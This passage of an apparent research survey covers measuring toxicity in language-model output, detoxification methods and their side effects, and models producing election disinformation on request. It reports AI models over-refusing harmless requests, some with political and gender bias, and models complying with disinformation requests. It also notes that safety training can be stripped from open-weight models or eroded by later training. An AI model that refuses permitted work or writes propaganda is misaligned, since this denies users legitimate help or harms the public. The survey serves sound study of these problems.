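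Context also affects whether raters call a comment toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports two sets of ratings for the same sample of replies from a large collection of news comments. The original raters saw each reply on its own and called 7.2% toxic. A second group also saw the comment being answered and called only 1.2% toxic. The two groups were different people, so context may not explain the whole difference.

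Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it or why, so it has little basis for distinguishing a slur in a history lesson from the same slur in an attack. Missing context can also hide toxicity, because researchers usually test a language model by scoring its continuation without the prompt. If a user asks whether a country should expel everyone of a certain faith and the model replies "Yes, all of them", the classifier receives only those four harmless-looking words.

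### Why the closure of Perspective matters

Perspective API stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and closes on 31 December. Its closure notice cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and says Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective or score a new model on the same scale.

Repeating a measurement was already difficult, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same *RealToxicityPrompts* texts in February 2023. The number of prompts classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The models' continuations also scored lower when they were rescored, so GPT-2's rate of 48% comes from the 2020 version of Perspective.

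The updates also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, ranked 37 language models partly by the share of their outputs that Perspective marked as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs, the share changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Papers that copied older scores for comparison could make a new method look better than it was, because Jigsaw had updated Perspective in the meantime.

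Relying on one tool also made its errors harder to notice. Developers used Perspective to remove toxic pages from pretraining data, and researchers used it to label the data for new classifiers and then to test the results. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect from the training data, and the dialect's absence then counts as an improvement in the final test. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective was unusually well documented, so the amount of criticism it received is not evidence that it was worse than its closed competitors.

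### The proposed replacements

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective. They also set out ten requirements for a successor, including fixed version numbers, separate tests for each language, open training data, and independence from the systems it evaluates. They want Jigsaw to release its models and rating instructions, and they want scientific associations to create a permanent body to maintain such tools, but the plan has no budget yet.

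None of the existing tools meets all these requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its standard name points to the latest model, so OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy. This makes the definition of harm explicit, but each research group can write a different one.

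Scores from different tools also aren't interchangeable. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores on a set of tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's service. A researcher who switches tools halfway through a study may mistake a difference between the tools for a change in toxicity.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a chat model whether a text is toxic. They can also ask it how severe the toxicity is, which Perspective's general toxicity score does not measure. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used language models for this reason and had them rate posts from 1 to 5.

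A judge's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) measured both rates on ToxiGen sentences. Yue and Vance compared judges with the majority view of human raters on news comments, and Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with human labels on machine-written text about identity groups.

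| Judge | Text | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat version) | ToxiGen | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (chat version) | ToxiGen | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | ToxiGen | 30.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B (chat version) | ToxiGen | 46.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Machine-written text about identity groups | 18% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | News comments | 19% | 35% |
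| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | News comments | 23% | 25% |

A small Llama model appears nearly perfect, while much newer and stronger models make many errors, but different test texts probably explain most of the gap. ToxiGen consists of single statements about groups, and because it has been public since 2022, later models may have seen it in training. News comments are messier, and people disagree about them more. An error rate measured on one kind of text is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error rate on another.

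False positives matter most when toxicity is rare. The majority of human raters judged about 7.5% of the news comments toxic, so roughly four out of five comments that Haiku flagged were harmless by the same standard.

Yue and Vance found that these false alarms were more common in comments containing "you" or related words. Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" as toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post". The majority of human raters might have missed some subtle hostility, but the pattern was nearly as strong among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong.

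This bias can produce a false finding. Replies deeper in a thread are more likely to address someone, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Showing Haiku the previous comment made the error worse. Haiku did not have this bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so it may be less of a problem when researchers test chatbots than when they study forums.

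Yue and Vance proved that even a judge that agrees closely with people, with a kappa of 0.9, could report a clear rise or fall in toxicity where the human labels showed almost no change. Simple percentage agreement is even less informative, because two judges that each call a random 95% of texts harmless will agree about 90% of the time by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges can be fairly consistent with themselves but disagree substantially with one another, and concluded that they are better suited to clear, surface-level signals than to cases that depend on context.

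*TriEval* (2026) replaces Perspective with a language-model judge to make results reproducible. That works only if researchers keep the same model and publish their prompts and settings. Otherwise a company can update the judge, as Jigsaw updated Perspective. Testing can also become circular again. Becker and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool performed best on their newer dataset, which GPT-5-mini had labelled. They think this is probably because the tool and the labelling model both come from OpenAI.

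Combining a judge with human raters is more reliable. Yue and Vance have people label a sample of comments, then use those labels to correct the judge's results for the rest. In their simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend in a collection of 1.25 million comments.

### What a low score establishes

A low score is good evidence that a model rarely produced slurs, swearing or open insults in response to the test prompts. If the same version of a classifier scored two models on the same prompts, a large difference in their scores probably reflects a real difference in toxicity. A small difference may come from style, such as one model addressing the user more often.

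When models are rarely toxic, the classifier's errors can hide large differences between them. The measured rate includes both the toxic replies that the classifier catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose it misses 10% of toxic replies and flags 1% of harmless ones. A model that is toxic in 1% of its replies will have a measured rate of about 1.9%, and one that is toxic in 0.1% will have a measured rate of about 1.1%. The first model produces toxic replies ten times as often, but its measured rate is less than twice as high.

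A low toxicity score is weak evidence that a model avoids implicit hate, short answers that endorse a hateful question, or toxicity in languages where nobody has checked the classifier. The score also doesn't measure truth, since an invented news report in neutral prose contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to flag. A model can also achieve a low score by avoiding subjects and dialects that the classifier wrongly associates with abuse, so a toxicity test may count a refusal to discuss gay people at all as an improvement.

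## How developers reduce toxic output, and what each method costs

A toxic reply can come from the pretraining data, later training or the text the model receives, and developers can intervene at each point. They can also change the model's probabilities while it generates text, or check an answer before anyone reads it. Almost every study of these methods measures success with Perspective or a similar classifier, so the classifier's errors affect the results.

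### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct approach is to score every document in the pretraining collection for toxicity, delete those above some threshold and train a model on the rest. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They used C4, a large collection of web pages that already excluded pages containing words from a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms. They trained separate models with 1.4 billion parameters on all of C4 and on three versions filtered with Perspective, then ran Gehman and colleagues' *RealToxicityPrompts* test on each.

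| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The first filter reduced toxicity the most relative to the amount of text it removed. It discarded 15% of the documents and cut toxicity on non-toxic prompts by more than a third. The strictest filter discarded almost four fifths of the collection, yet the model still produced toxic text for 41% of toxic prompts. This is probably partly because a model can form an insult from words it learned in harmless text, especially when the prompt is already toxic.

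The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters. Its average loss per token rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, which a developer might accept, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones. Its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

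Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot make a finished model less toxic. It also needs a classifier that works in every language in the collection and does not mistake local idioms for toxicity, a risk Dan and colleagues warn about.

### Further training on clean text

Developers can continue pretraining an existing model on documents that a classifier rates as harmless. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 documents. Its toxicity probability fell from 48% to 23% on non-toxic prompts and from 88% to 59% on toxic ones. This method takes far less compute than pretraining a new model, and it works because the model's parameters shift towards the kind of text it has seen most recently.

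The same team tried a lighter version, marking training documents as toxic or non-toxic and then putting the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. The probability fell only to 44%. The label evidently influenced the output much less than the prompt did.

Training on clean text makes a model less likely to use toxic language. But clean text doesn't indicate specifically what to avoid, so the model also becomes less likely to produce anything else that is rare in that text.

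### Preference training and written principles

Preference training gives the model a more specific signal because it compares a better answer with a worse one. Developers' own publications describe it as a central safeguard in chat models. In 2022, OpenAI published its method for training models on people's choices between answers, and Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces many of those choices with a list of written principles. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar, 2026) summarises the two phases of Constitutional AI. First the model criticises its own answers, revises them and learns from the revisions. Then a model compares pairs of answers, and its judgments replace human ratings in further training. This reduces human labelling, and outsiders can read and dispute the principles if the company publishes them.

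A widely used technique called direct preference optimisation shows how a pair of answers changes a model. Training reduces this penalty:

penalty = −ln σ(β × [ln(r₁) − ln(r₂)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ is the preferred answer's probability in the model being trained divided by its probability in the original model, and r₂ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. At the start both ratios are 1, so the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a polite answer and halves that of an abusive one, r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 0.5. With β set to 1, the penalty falls to about 0.22. The abusive answer is then less likely but still possible.

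In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang and colleagues used this technique on models that had already gone through preference training, and had the models generate their own training pairs. Each model listed expressions from its own output that it classified as toxic. When one appeared in later output, the model checked whether the whole sentence was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. The rewrite became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. With prompts from ToxiGen, the test set of mostly implicit hate, the share of toxic outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.2 3B.

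The starting rates show how far ordinary preference training can fall short on prompts that resemble hateful statements. The worst cases also improved little with the extra training. The highest toxicity score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96.8% to 90.6%, while the perplexity of its output rose from 1.85 to 4.44. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a value of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues consider a value below 5 a sign of good quality, and scores on a general-knowledge test did not fall.

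Preference training also works unevenly. Dan and colleagues cite experiments in which models complied with harmful requests more often in languages with little training data, in prompts that mixed languages, and in longer conversations. A developer who tests only single questions in English will therefore overestimate how safe a model is.

This training also doesn't seem to delete what the model learned before. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that it bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text rather than removing it. That would explain why later training can unintentionally weaken the protection. In one experiment that Dan and colleagues describe, teaching a model a new language, with no harmful examples, made it refuse harmful requests less reliably. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, because they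 control its parameters and the software that runs it.

### Changing the probabilities during generation

Some methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and act each time it picks a token. The simplest sets the probability of every word on a banned list to zero. Gehman and colleagues applied a public list of slurs and swear words to GPT-2, and toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%. Much toxic text contains no banned word, and Surana and colleagues point out that a ban on "kill" would prevent a discussion of killing cancer cells.

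PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Before each token, the software calculates which change in that activity would lower the classifier's toxicity score, makes a small change in that direction and runs the prediction again. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 17% with PPLM, the lowest in their comparison, but each text took 14 seconds to generate, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

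The 17% also makes PPLM look better than it should, because the researchers could generate only 10 continuations per prompt for it, compared with 25 for the other methods. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, plain GPT-2 would have scored about 23% with 10 continuations. Later results conflict. Welbl and colleagues found a fall from 44% to 25% for their own model, while another team found almost no effect on a larger GPT-2.

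That team, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, proposed an alternative that needs no access to the model's internal activity. It uses two extra models, which can be much smaller than the main one. The expert is a model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic. For each possible next token, the software combines three probabilities:

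new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

The symbol ∝ means the software then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and a value of 0 leaves the base model unchanged.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose that only "her" and "his" can come next, and that the three models give them these probabilities:

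| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert / anti-expert | Result with α = 1 | Result with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | 60% | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| "his" | 40% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 80% | 96% |

With α = 2, the value for "her" is 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15 and the value for "his" is 0.4 × 3² = 3.6. Dividing each by their sum, 3.75, gives 4% and 96%, so the model will now probably write that the man grabs his coat. A list of banned words could not have made this change, because "her" is an ordinary word that leads towards violence only in this sentence. The expert might still favour an absurd word, so the software first discards tokens that have a very low probability under the base model.

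Liu and colleagues compared the method with competing methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, but used only 1,000 for PPLM because it was so slow. GeDi, the closest of these methods, also uses a second language model to change the probabilities. The researchers used a larger GPT-2 to measure the text's perplexity, which is higher when the text is less natural.

| Method applied to GPT-2 Large | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
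|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

With as few as 650 toxic comments and about three minutes of training, DExperts brought toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. It also worked on the smallest GPT-3, although OpenAI let outsiders see only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Human raters found a smaller improvement. They rated DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. The raters compared single continuations, most of which were probably harmless from either model, whereas toxicity probability reflects the worst of 25. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same formula to produce hateful text just by swapping the expert and the anti-expert.

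Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2026 with the smallest GPT-2. They drew one continuation per prompt and counted it as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5. On prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 95.8% of plain GPT-2's continuations were safe, compared with 100% of DExperts'. On ToxiGen, 98.5% of DExperts' continuations were safe. The researchers conclude that the method is weaker against implicit hate, probably because the anti-expert was trained on openly abusive comments.

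Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support. They did not run plain GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so the 1.5% could be a large improvement or none at all. They also relied on Perspective to find a kind of hate that it tends to miss, so the true failure rate may be higher. The 100% result is also less impressive given that the unprotected model is already safe in almost 96% of cases.

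In the replication, the method increased the time per text tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, and to 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues suggest that ToxiGen took longer because its prompts are more difficult, but they also allowed 30 tokens for those prompts instead of 20, which alone would raise 2.0 seconds to about 3.0. Liu and colleagues had measured a slowdown of 2 to 3.5 times. This is closer to what one would expect from running three models instead of one, so some of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from how the replication ran them.

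### Changing the model's internal activity

Two methods from 2026 change a model's internal activity without PPLM's repeated calculations. This activity is a long list of numbers for each token, and both methods assume that particular directions in it represent toxicity. If so, software can push the activity away from those directions while the model generates text.

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the activity of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model such as Llama 3 8B has about a thousand. The researchers collected pairs of toxic and harmless sentences with the same meaning and estimated how much toxicity depends on each head. A head scores highly if the text would be toxic with a certain pattern of activity in that head and harmless without it. They then shifted the activity of the 36 highest-scoring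 heads by the average difference in activity between the harmless and the toxic sentences.

On prompts derived from ToxiGen, Llama 3 8B's average toxicity score fell from 0.250 to 0.183, while perplexity stayed at 13.0. An older way of choosing the heads, by how accurately their activity predicts toxicity, gave a score of 0.208. Two people rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced each text, and the average toxicity rating fell by 23.3%, a difference of only about three toxic texts.

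Stronger steering can make the text much less fluent. On another dataset, Wang and colleagues used 72 heads and doubled the strength, which lowered the toxicity score from 0.475 to 0.011 but also lowered the fluency rating from 1.47 to 0.45 on a three-point scale. The toxicity score may be that low only because the text had become too incoherent to be toxic.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, work on the last layer of the model, just before it turns its activity into probabilities. They had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and removed words one at a time to see which of them made the text toxic. They then calculated which changes in the last layer would make those words more likely, and found the few directions that these changes had most in common. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a subspace. Before each token, the software subtracts part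 of the activity that lies in it:

new activity = h − βPh

Here h is the original activity, Ph is the part of it inside the toxic subspace, and β sets how much of that part to remove. If the activity measures 6 along a toxic direction and 2 along an unrelated one, β = 0.5 reduces the 6 to 3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. In principle, the rest of the model's knowledge is unaffected.

With this setting, the toxicity of Mistral 7B on especially difficult prompts fell from 50.4% to 31.4%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 7.7 to 9.2, and average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed. Above β = 0.7, perplexity rose sharply. On GPT-2 Medium, the method barely reduced toxicity, from 54.3% to 53.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of small models, but an earlier editing method called DETOX cut the same model's toxicity to 24.5%. The toxic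 directions may not lie in the last layer of every model.

Their examples also show that a harmless continuation can be a complete success by toxicity score and still not be a good one. Given an abusive prompt asking what somebody had been thinking, the steered model continued with a remark about a job in the service industry and then repeated "I'm a writer" three times.

### Checking inputs and outputs

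A guard classifier is a separate program that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both. If it finds a problem, the product can refuse, generate another answer or pass the case to a person. The developer can update the classifier without retraining the main model, and a deployer can add one to a model that somebody else built. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are published examples.

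Welbl and colleagues tested a simple output check that generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier rated almost certainly harmless. If none passed, it returned the least toxic of the four. Toxicity probability fell from 44% to 5% on non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 31% on toxic ones, a larger reduction than even the strictest data filter achieved. Combining the two methods lowered the figures to 1% and 8%.

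Repeated sampling would produce this gap between the two kinds of prompt. If half of a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, four in a row will be toxic only about 6% of the time. If 90% are toxic, that happens about 66% of the time, and the software has nothing acceptable to choose from. A chatbot can avoid this problem by refusing, but then it needs a classifier that correctly identifies when to refuse.

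More attempts do not help against toxicity that the classifier misses, such as politely worded contempt for a minority. Surana and colleagues cite a study in which Llama Guard and ShieldGemma often classified hate speech expressed through metaphor as harmless.

Once a model has been strongly detoxified, lowering its toxicity score further will mainly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the continuations from such models that Perspective still scored above 0.75, and the raters considered most of them harmless. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

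### Text by and about minorities

Nearly all of these methods learn from labelled comments, so they inherit the classifiers' bias against some dialects and identity terms. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured the effects on GPT-2 Medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. PPLM made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, multiplying its perplexity by 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for those containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

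Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared continuations also found that detoxified models were worse at staying on topic, particularly when the prompt was in African American English.

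Xu and colleagues attribute this to the faults in the labelled comments that also bias toxicity classifiers. A method that learns to avoid toxic comments also learns to avoid the dialect and the names. People who speak African American English may have to change how they write for such a system to understand them. Xu and colleagues also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

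Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with filtered training data. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses as well as those about male actors, but the filtered models were worse at predicting the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

They also show that this kind of measurement can miss serious harm. If a filter on a model's output lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the average penalty on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than −ln(ε)/n per token. For example, if a filter blocked 99 out of 100 texts about actresses and no other texts, the penalty on a 100-token text would rise by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046 per token. The model would look almost unchanged by that measure, even though it would hardly ever write about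 actresses.

The strictest data filter still seems to have benefited speakers of both dialects. When people rated the continuations of tweets, the filter had reduced toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 after prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 after prompts in white-aligned English. With 100 texts per group, the difference between the dialects is too small to mean much. Welbl and colleagues also argue that the damage isn't inevitable, because a less biased classifier would cause less of it. Xu and colleagues agree that better labels would help, though such labels cost more to collect.

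Both studies used small base models from before 2022, so their figures are not estimates for current chatbots, which are trained on comparisons of whole answers as well as on classifier scores. The cause they identified could still affect chatbots, because a rater who misreads a dialect in a comment will probably misread it in a chatbot's answer.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, or giving a weakened answer, because the request resembles a harmful one. A novelist who asks for dialogue for an abusive husband may get a lecture, and a moderator who asks what a coded insult means may get no answer. Over-refusal can also affect harmless political requests.

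Some over-refusal is hard to avoid because harmless answers far outnumber toxic ones. Suppose one answer in a thousand is toxic, and a guard classifier blocks 90% of toxic answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it blocks 900 toxic ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or about eleven harmless answers for every toxic one. A stricter threshold would catch some of the remaining 100 toxic answers but also block more harmless ones.

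How much a developer should block depends on how much harm the toxic text would do and how much harm comes from blocking acceptable text. A homework helper for young children can reasonably block more than a tool for historians. The harm from blocking acceptable text is easy to overlook, because a model that refused every request would have a toxicity probability of zero.

Developers can reduce the side effects by intervening only when a classifier predicts toxicity. When Singh and colleagues tried this with their method, Mistral 7B's toxicity fell to 28.6%, lower than with constant intervention, and perplexity rose to 8.6 instead of 9.2. Preference training can also help if the comparisons include harmless requests with alarming words and reward the model for answering them. Like labelling data for a classifier, this depends on raters who can tell such requests from harmful ones.

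### The case for keeping some toxic text

Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising toxic language, because the model sees less of it in training. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on the internal activity of their models. Its F1 score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the one with the strictest filter. A chatbot needs this ability to moderate comments, explain why a remark is insulting, or detect insults in its own drafts.

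Li and colleagues go further and argue that toxic pretraining data can make the final model less toxic. They reason that a model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so some concepts must share directions. They define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the two directions are the same or exactly opposite). In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the pattern became more common. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

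To test this on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo 1B, a small open model, on the same amount of text from C4 plus different amounts from 4chan, a forum known for its abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But they also became better at identifying toxic statements, and simple classifiers detected toxicity from their attention heads more accurately, by about one percentage point on average. When the researchers steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity, the versions trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than the version trained with none. The benefit shrank beyond a certain share, and the researchers do not recommend 25%.

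The result weakens the case for removing every toxic page, and it fits the table of Welbl's filters, where the first 15% of deletions brought most of the benefit. It is less clear that developers should add toxic text on purpose. The experiment used a model with one billion parameters. C4 is also cleaner than much of the web text that developers collect, so an ordinary collection may already contain enough toxic text. The benefit also appears only after the correction, and the base model is more toxic without it.

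## How models write fake news and propaganda on request

Methods that reduce toxic language would not stop a model from writing a calm, well-organised report of a riot that never took place. Whether a model produces such a report on request depends on how well it writes and whether its developer has trained it to decline. Early studies concentrated on writing ability, but recent ones examine whether models comply, because current models can clearly write well enough.

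### What a model changes, and what it cannot supply

The clearest change models bring to propaganda is a lower cost. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used press reports about Russian operations to estimate the cost of having a person write a short social media post. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an expected cost of $0.44 per post. Generating the same post with a model cost between $0.0006 and $0.024 at 2023 prices.

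Few operators would publish everything a model produces without reading it first. Musser therefore compared people who write posts with people who review a model's drafts. The second arrangement is cheaper if

(w / (αL) + c) / p < w / L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster that person can review a draft than write one, c is the cost of generating a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. If a handwritten post costs $0.44, reviewing is four times as fast as writing, and each draft costs $0.01 to generate, then a reviewed draft costs $0.11 + $0.01 = $0.12. If half the drafts are usable, each published post costs $0.24, a saving of about 45%. The model saves money if more than about 27% of its drafts are usable.

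Musser allowed for review speeds between 2 and 10 times the writing speed and put the break-even point at roughly 25%. A highly reliable model could save up to about 70%. Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage, so cheaper models would save little more unless the operator stops reviewing. An operator who only wants to distract people might skip review, because the quality of each post would hardly matter.

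*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for whole articles. At the rates of one Chinese content service, ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month, while Google's Gemini could generate the same number for about $0.30. This leaves out the cost of checking the articles, so the real saving would be smaller.

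Models also save time. One Russian operation expected its staff to write 200 comments in a shift, and a model can generate that many within minutes. Propagandists have often posted the same message from many accounts or swapped a few words according to fixed rules, and Musser notes that such repetition is a key sign of a coordinated campaign. Models make it easier to word each post differently, though the versions may still resemble one another. In two of three experiments by Williams and colleagues, readers were more likely to think a human wrote a text if it differed more from the model's other versions.

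A campaign also needs apparent supporters. Wei and colleagues describe research in which models simulate personas and write comments under news stories. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) warns that adversaries have moved from simple spam bots to AI systems that change personas and imitate human behaviour.

The quality of generated disinformation still varies between languages. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) found that about a quarter of the disinformation texts requested in Slovak did not match the requested language, compared with 1% of those in English. Some newer models also tended to agree with a false narrative even when asked to argue against it.

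A language model can write propaganda, but the people using it still have to find an audience. Around the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. Its posts, spread through 470 pages, accounts and groups, reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. A current model could write a week's worth of such content in an afternoon, but it would not provide established accounts or their followers. Musser points out that maintaining fake accounts and finding suitable channels may cost some operations more than writing does. Posts that reach people may also fail to persuade them, and researchers still disagree about the effect of the 2016 campaign.

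### Early tests of machine-written news

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model built to write news articles. Grover had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. It could write an article to match a given headline and details such as the date and the name of a publication.

The researchers compared human-written articles from reputable sites and from propaganda sites with Grover's versions of both. They used 100 articles of each kind, and three paid raters scored every article from 1 to 3. The average trustworthiness score for propaganda rose from 2.19 to 2.42 when Grover rewrote it. For ordinary news, raters scored the human-written articles as more trustworthy.

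Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that this question emphasises style. Grover was trained on mainstream news, so it probably gave propaganda a more professional tone. The test did not measure whether raters believed the claims. Grover's propaganda also matched its headlines slightly less well than the originals did, scoring 2.64 compared with 2.85.

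A year later, OpenAI tested whether people could recognise articles written by GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The company took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had eight models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans per model then judged a mixture of real and generated articles. Another group judged articles from a deliberately bad model, to check that people were paying attention.

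People who gave an opinion were right 86% of the time about articles from the deliberately bad model and 76% of the time about those from the smallest ordinary one. For the largest model, the full GPT-3, they were right 52% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 54%). They were also right 52% of the time in a second test with articles of about 500 words, so the result did not depend on the texts being short.

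The headlines in this test were real, but GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline and subtitle, so it made up the details. The article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of judgments on it were correct. Factual errors can reveal that a machine wrote an article, but only to readers who already know the facts or look them up.

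Grover and GPT-3 were base models, with no training to refuse requests.

### What chat models refuse

Williams and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, including some base models. They wrote 2,200 requests for a fictional disinformation campaign in the United Kingdom. Half of the campaign spread false information about voting, such as a changed election date, and the other half made false claims about 50 members of Parliament (MPs). The requests covered news articles, profiles for fake social media accounts, posts about the articles, and replies to the posts. None of the requests used special wording to get around a model's safeguards.

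Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for claims about MPs and 6.8% for voting information. Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of either kind of request. The oldest models also produced many incoherent answers, so a low refusal rate did not always mean a propagandist would have received something usable.

Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of 50 harmless questions about elections, although Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. All three models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often to write false accusations about female MPs than about male MPs, and about Labour MPs than about Conservatives. The accusations were the same for every MP, so the models were evidently responding to something other than the falsehood. Williams and colleagues suggest that the pretraining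 data, the safety training or both caused these differences.

In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in the UK tried to distinguish the models' texts from texts that another research team had written for the same requests. On average, participants judged texts from nine of the 13 models to be human-written more than half the time. The rate was 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher than for the texts humans had written. The models were less convincing when they wrote about a changed date for local elections in London than when they wrote about an MP, so local detail was still a weakness. Researchers wrote the human texts, and experienced propagandists might have been harder to match.

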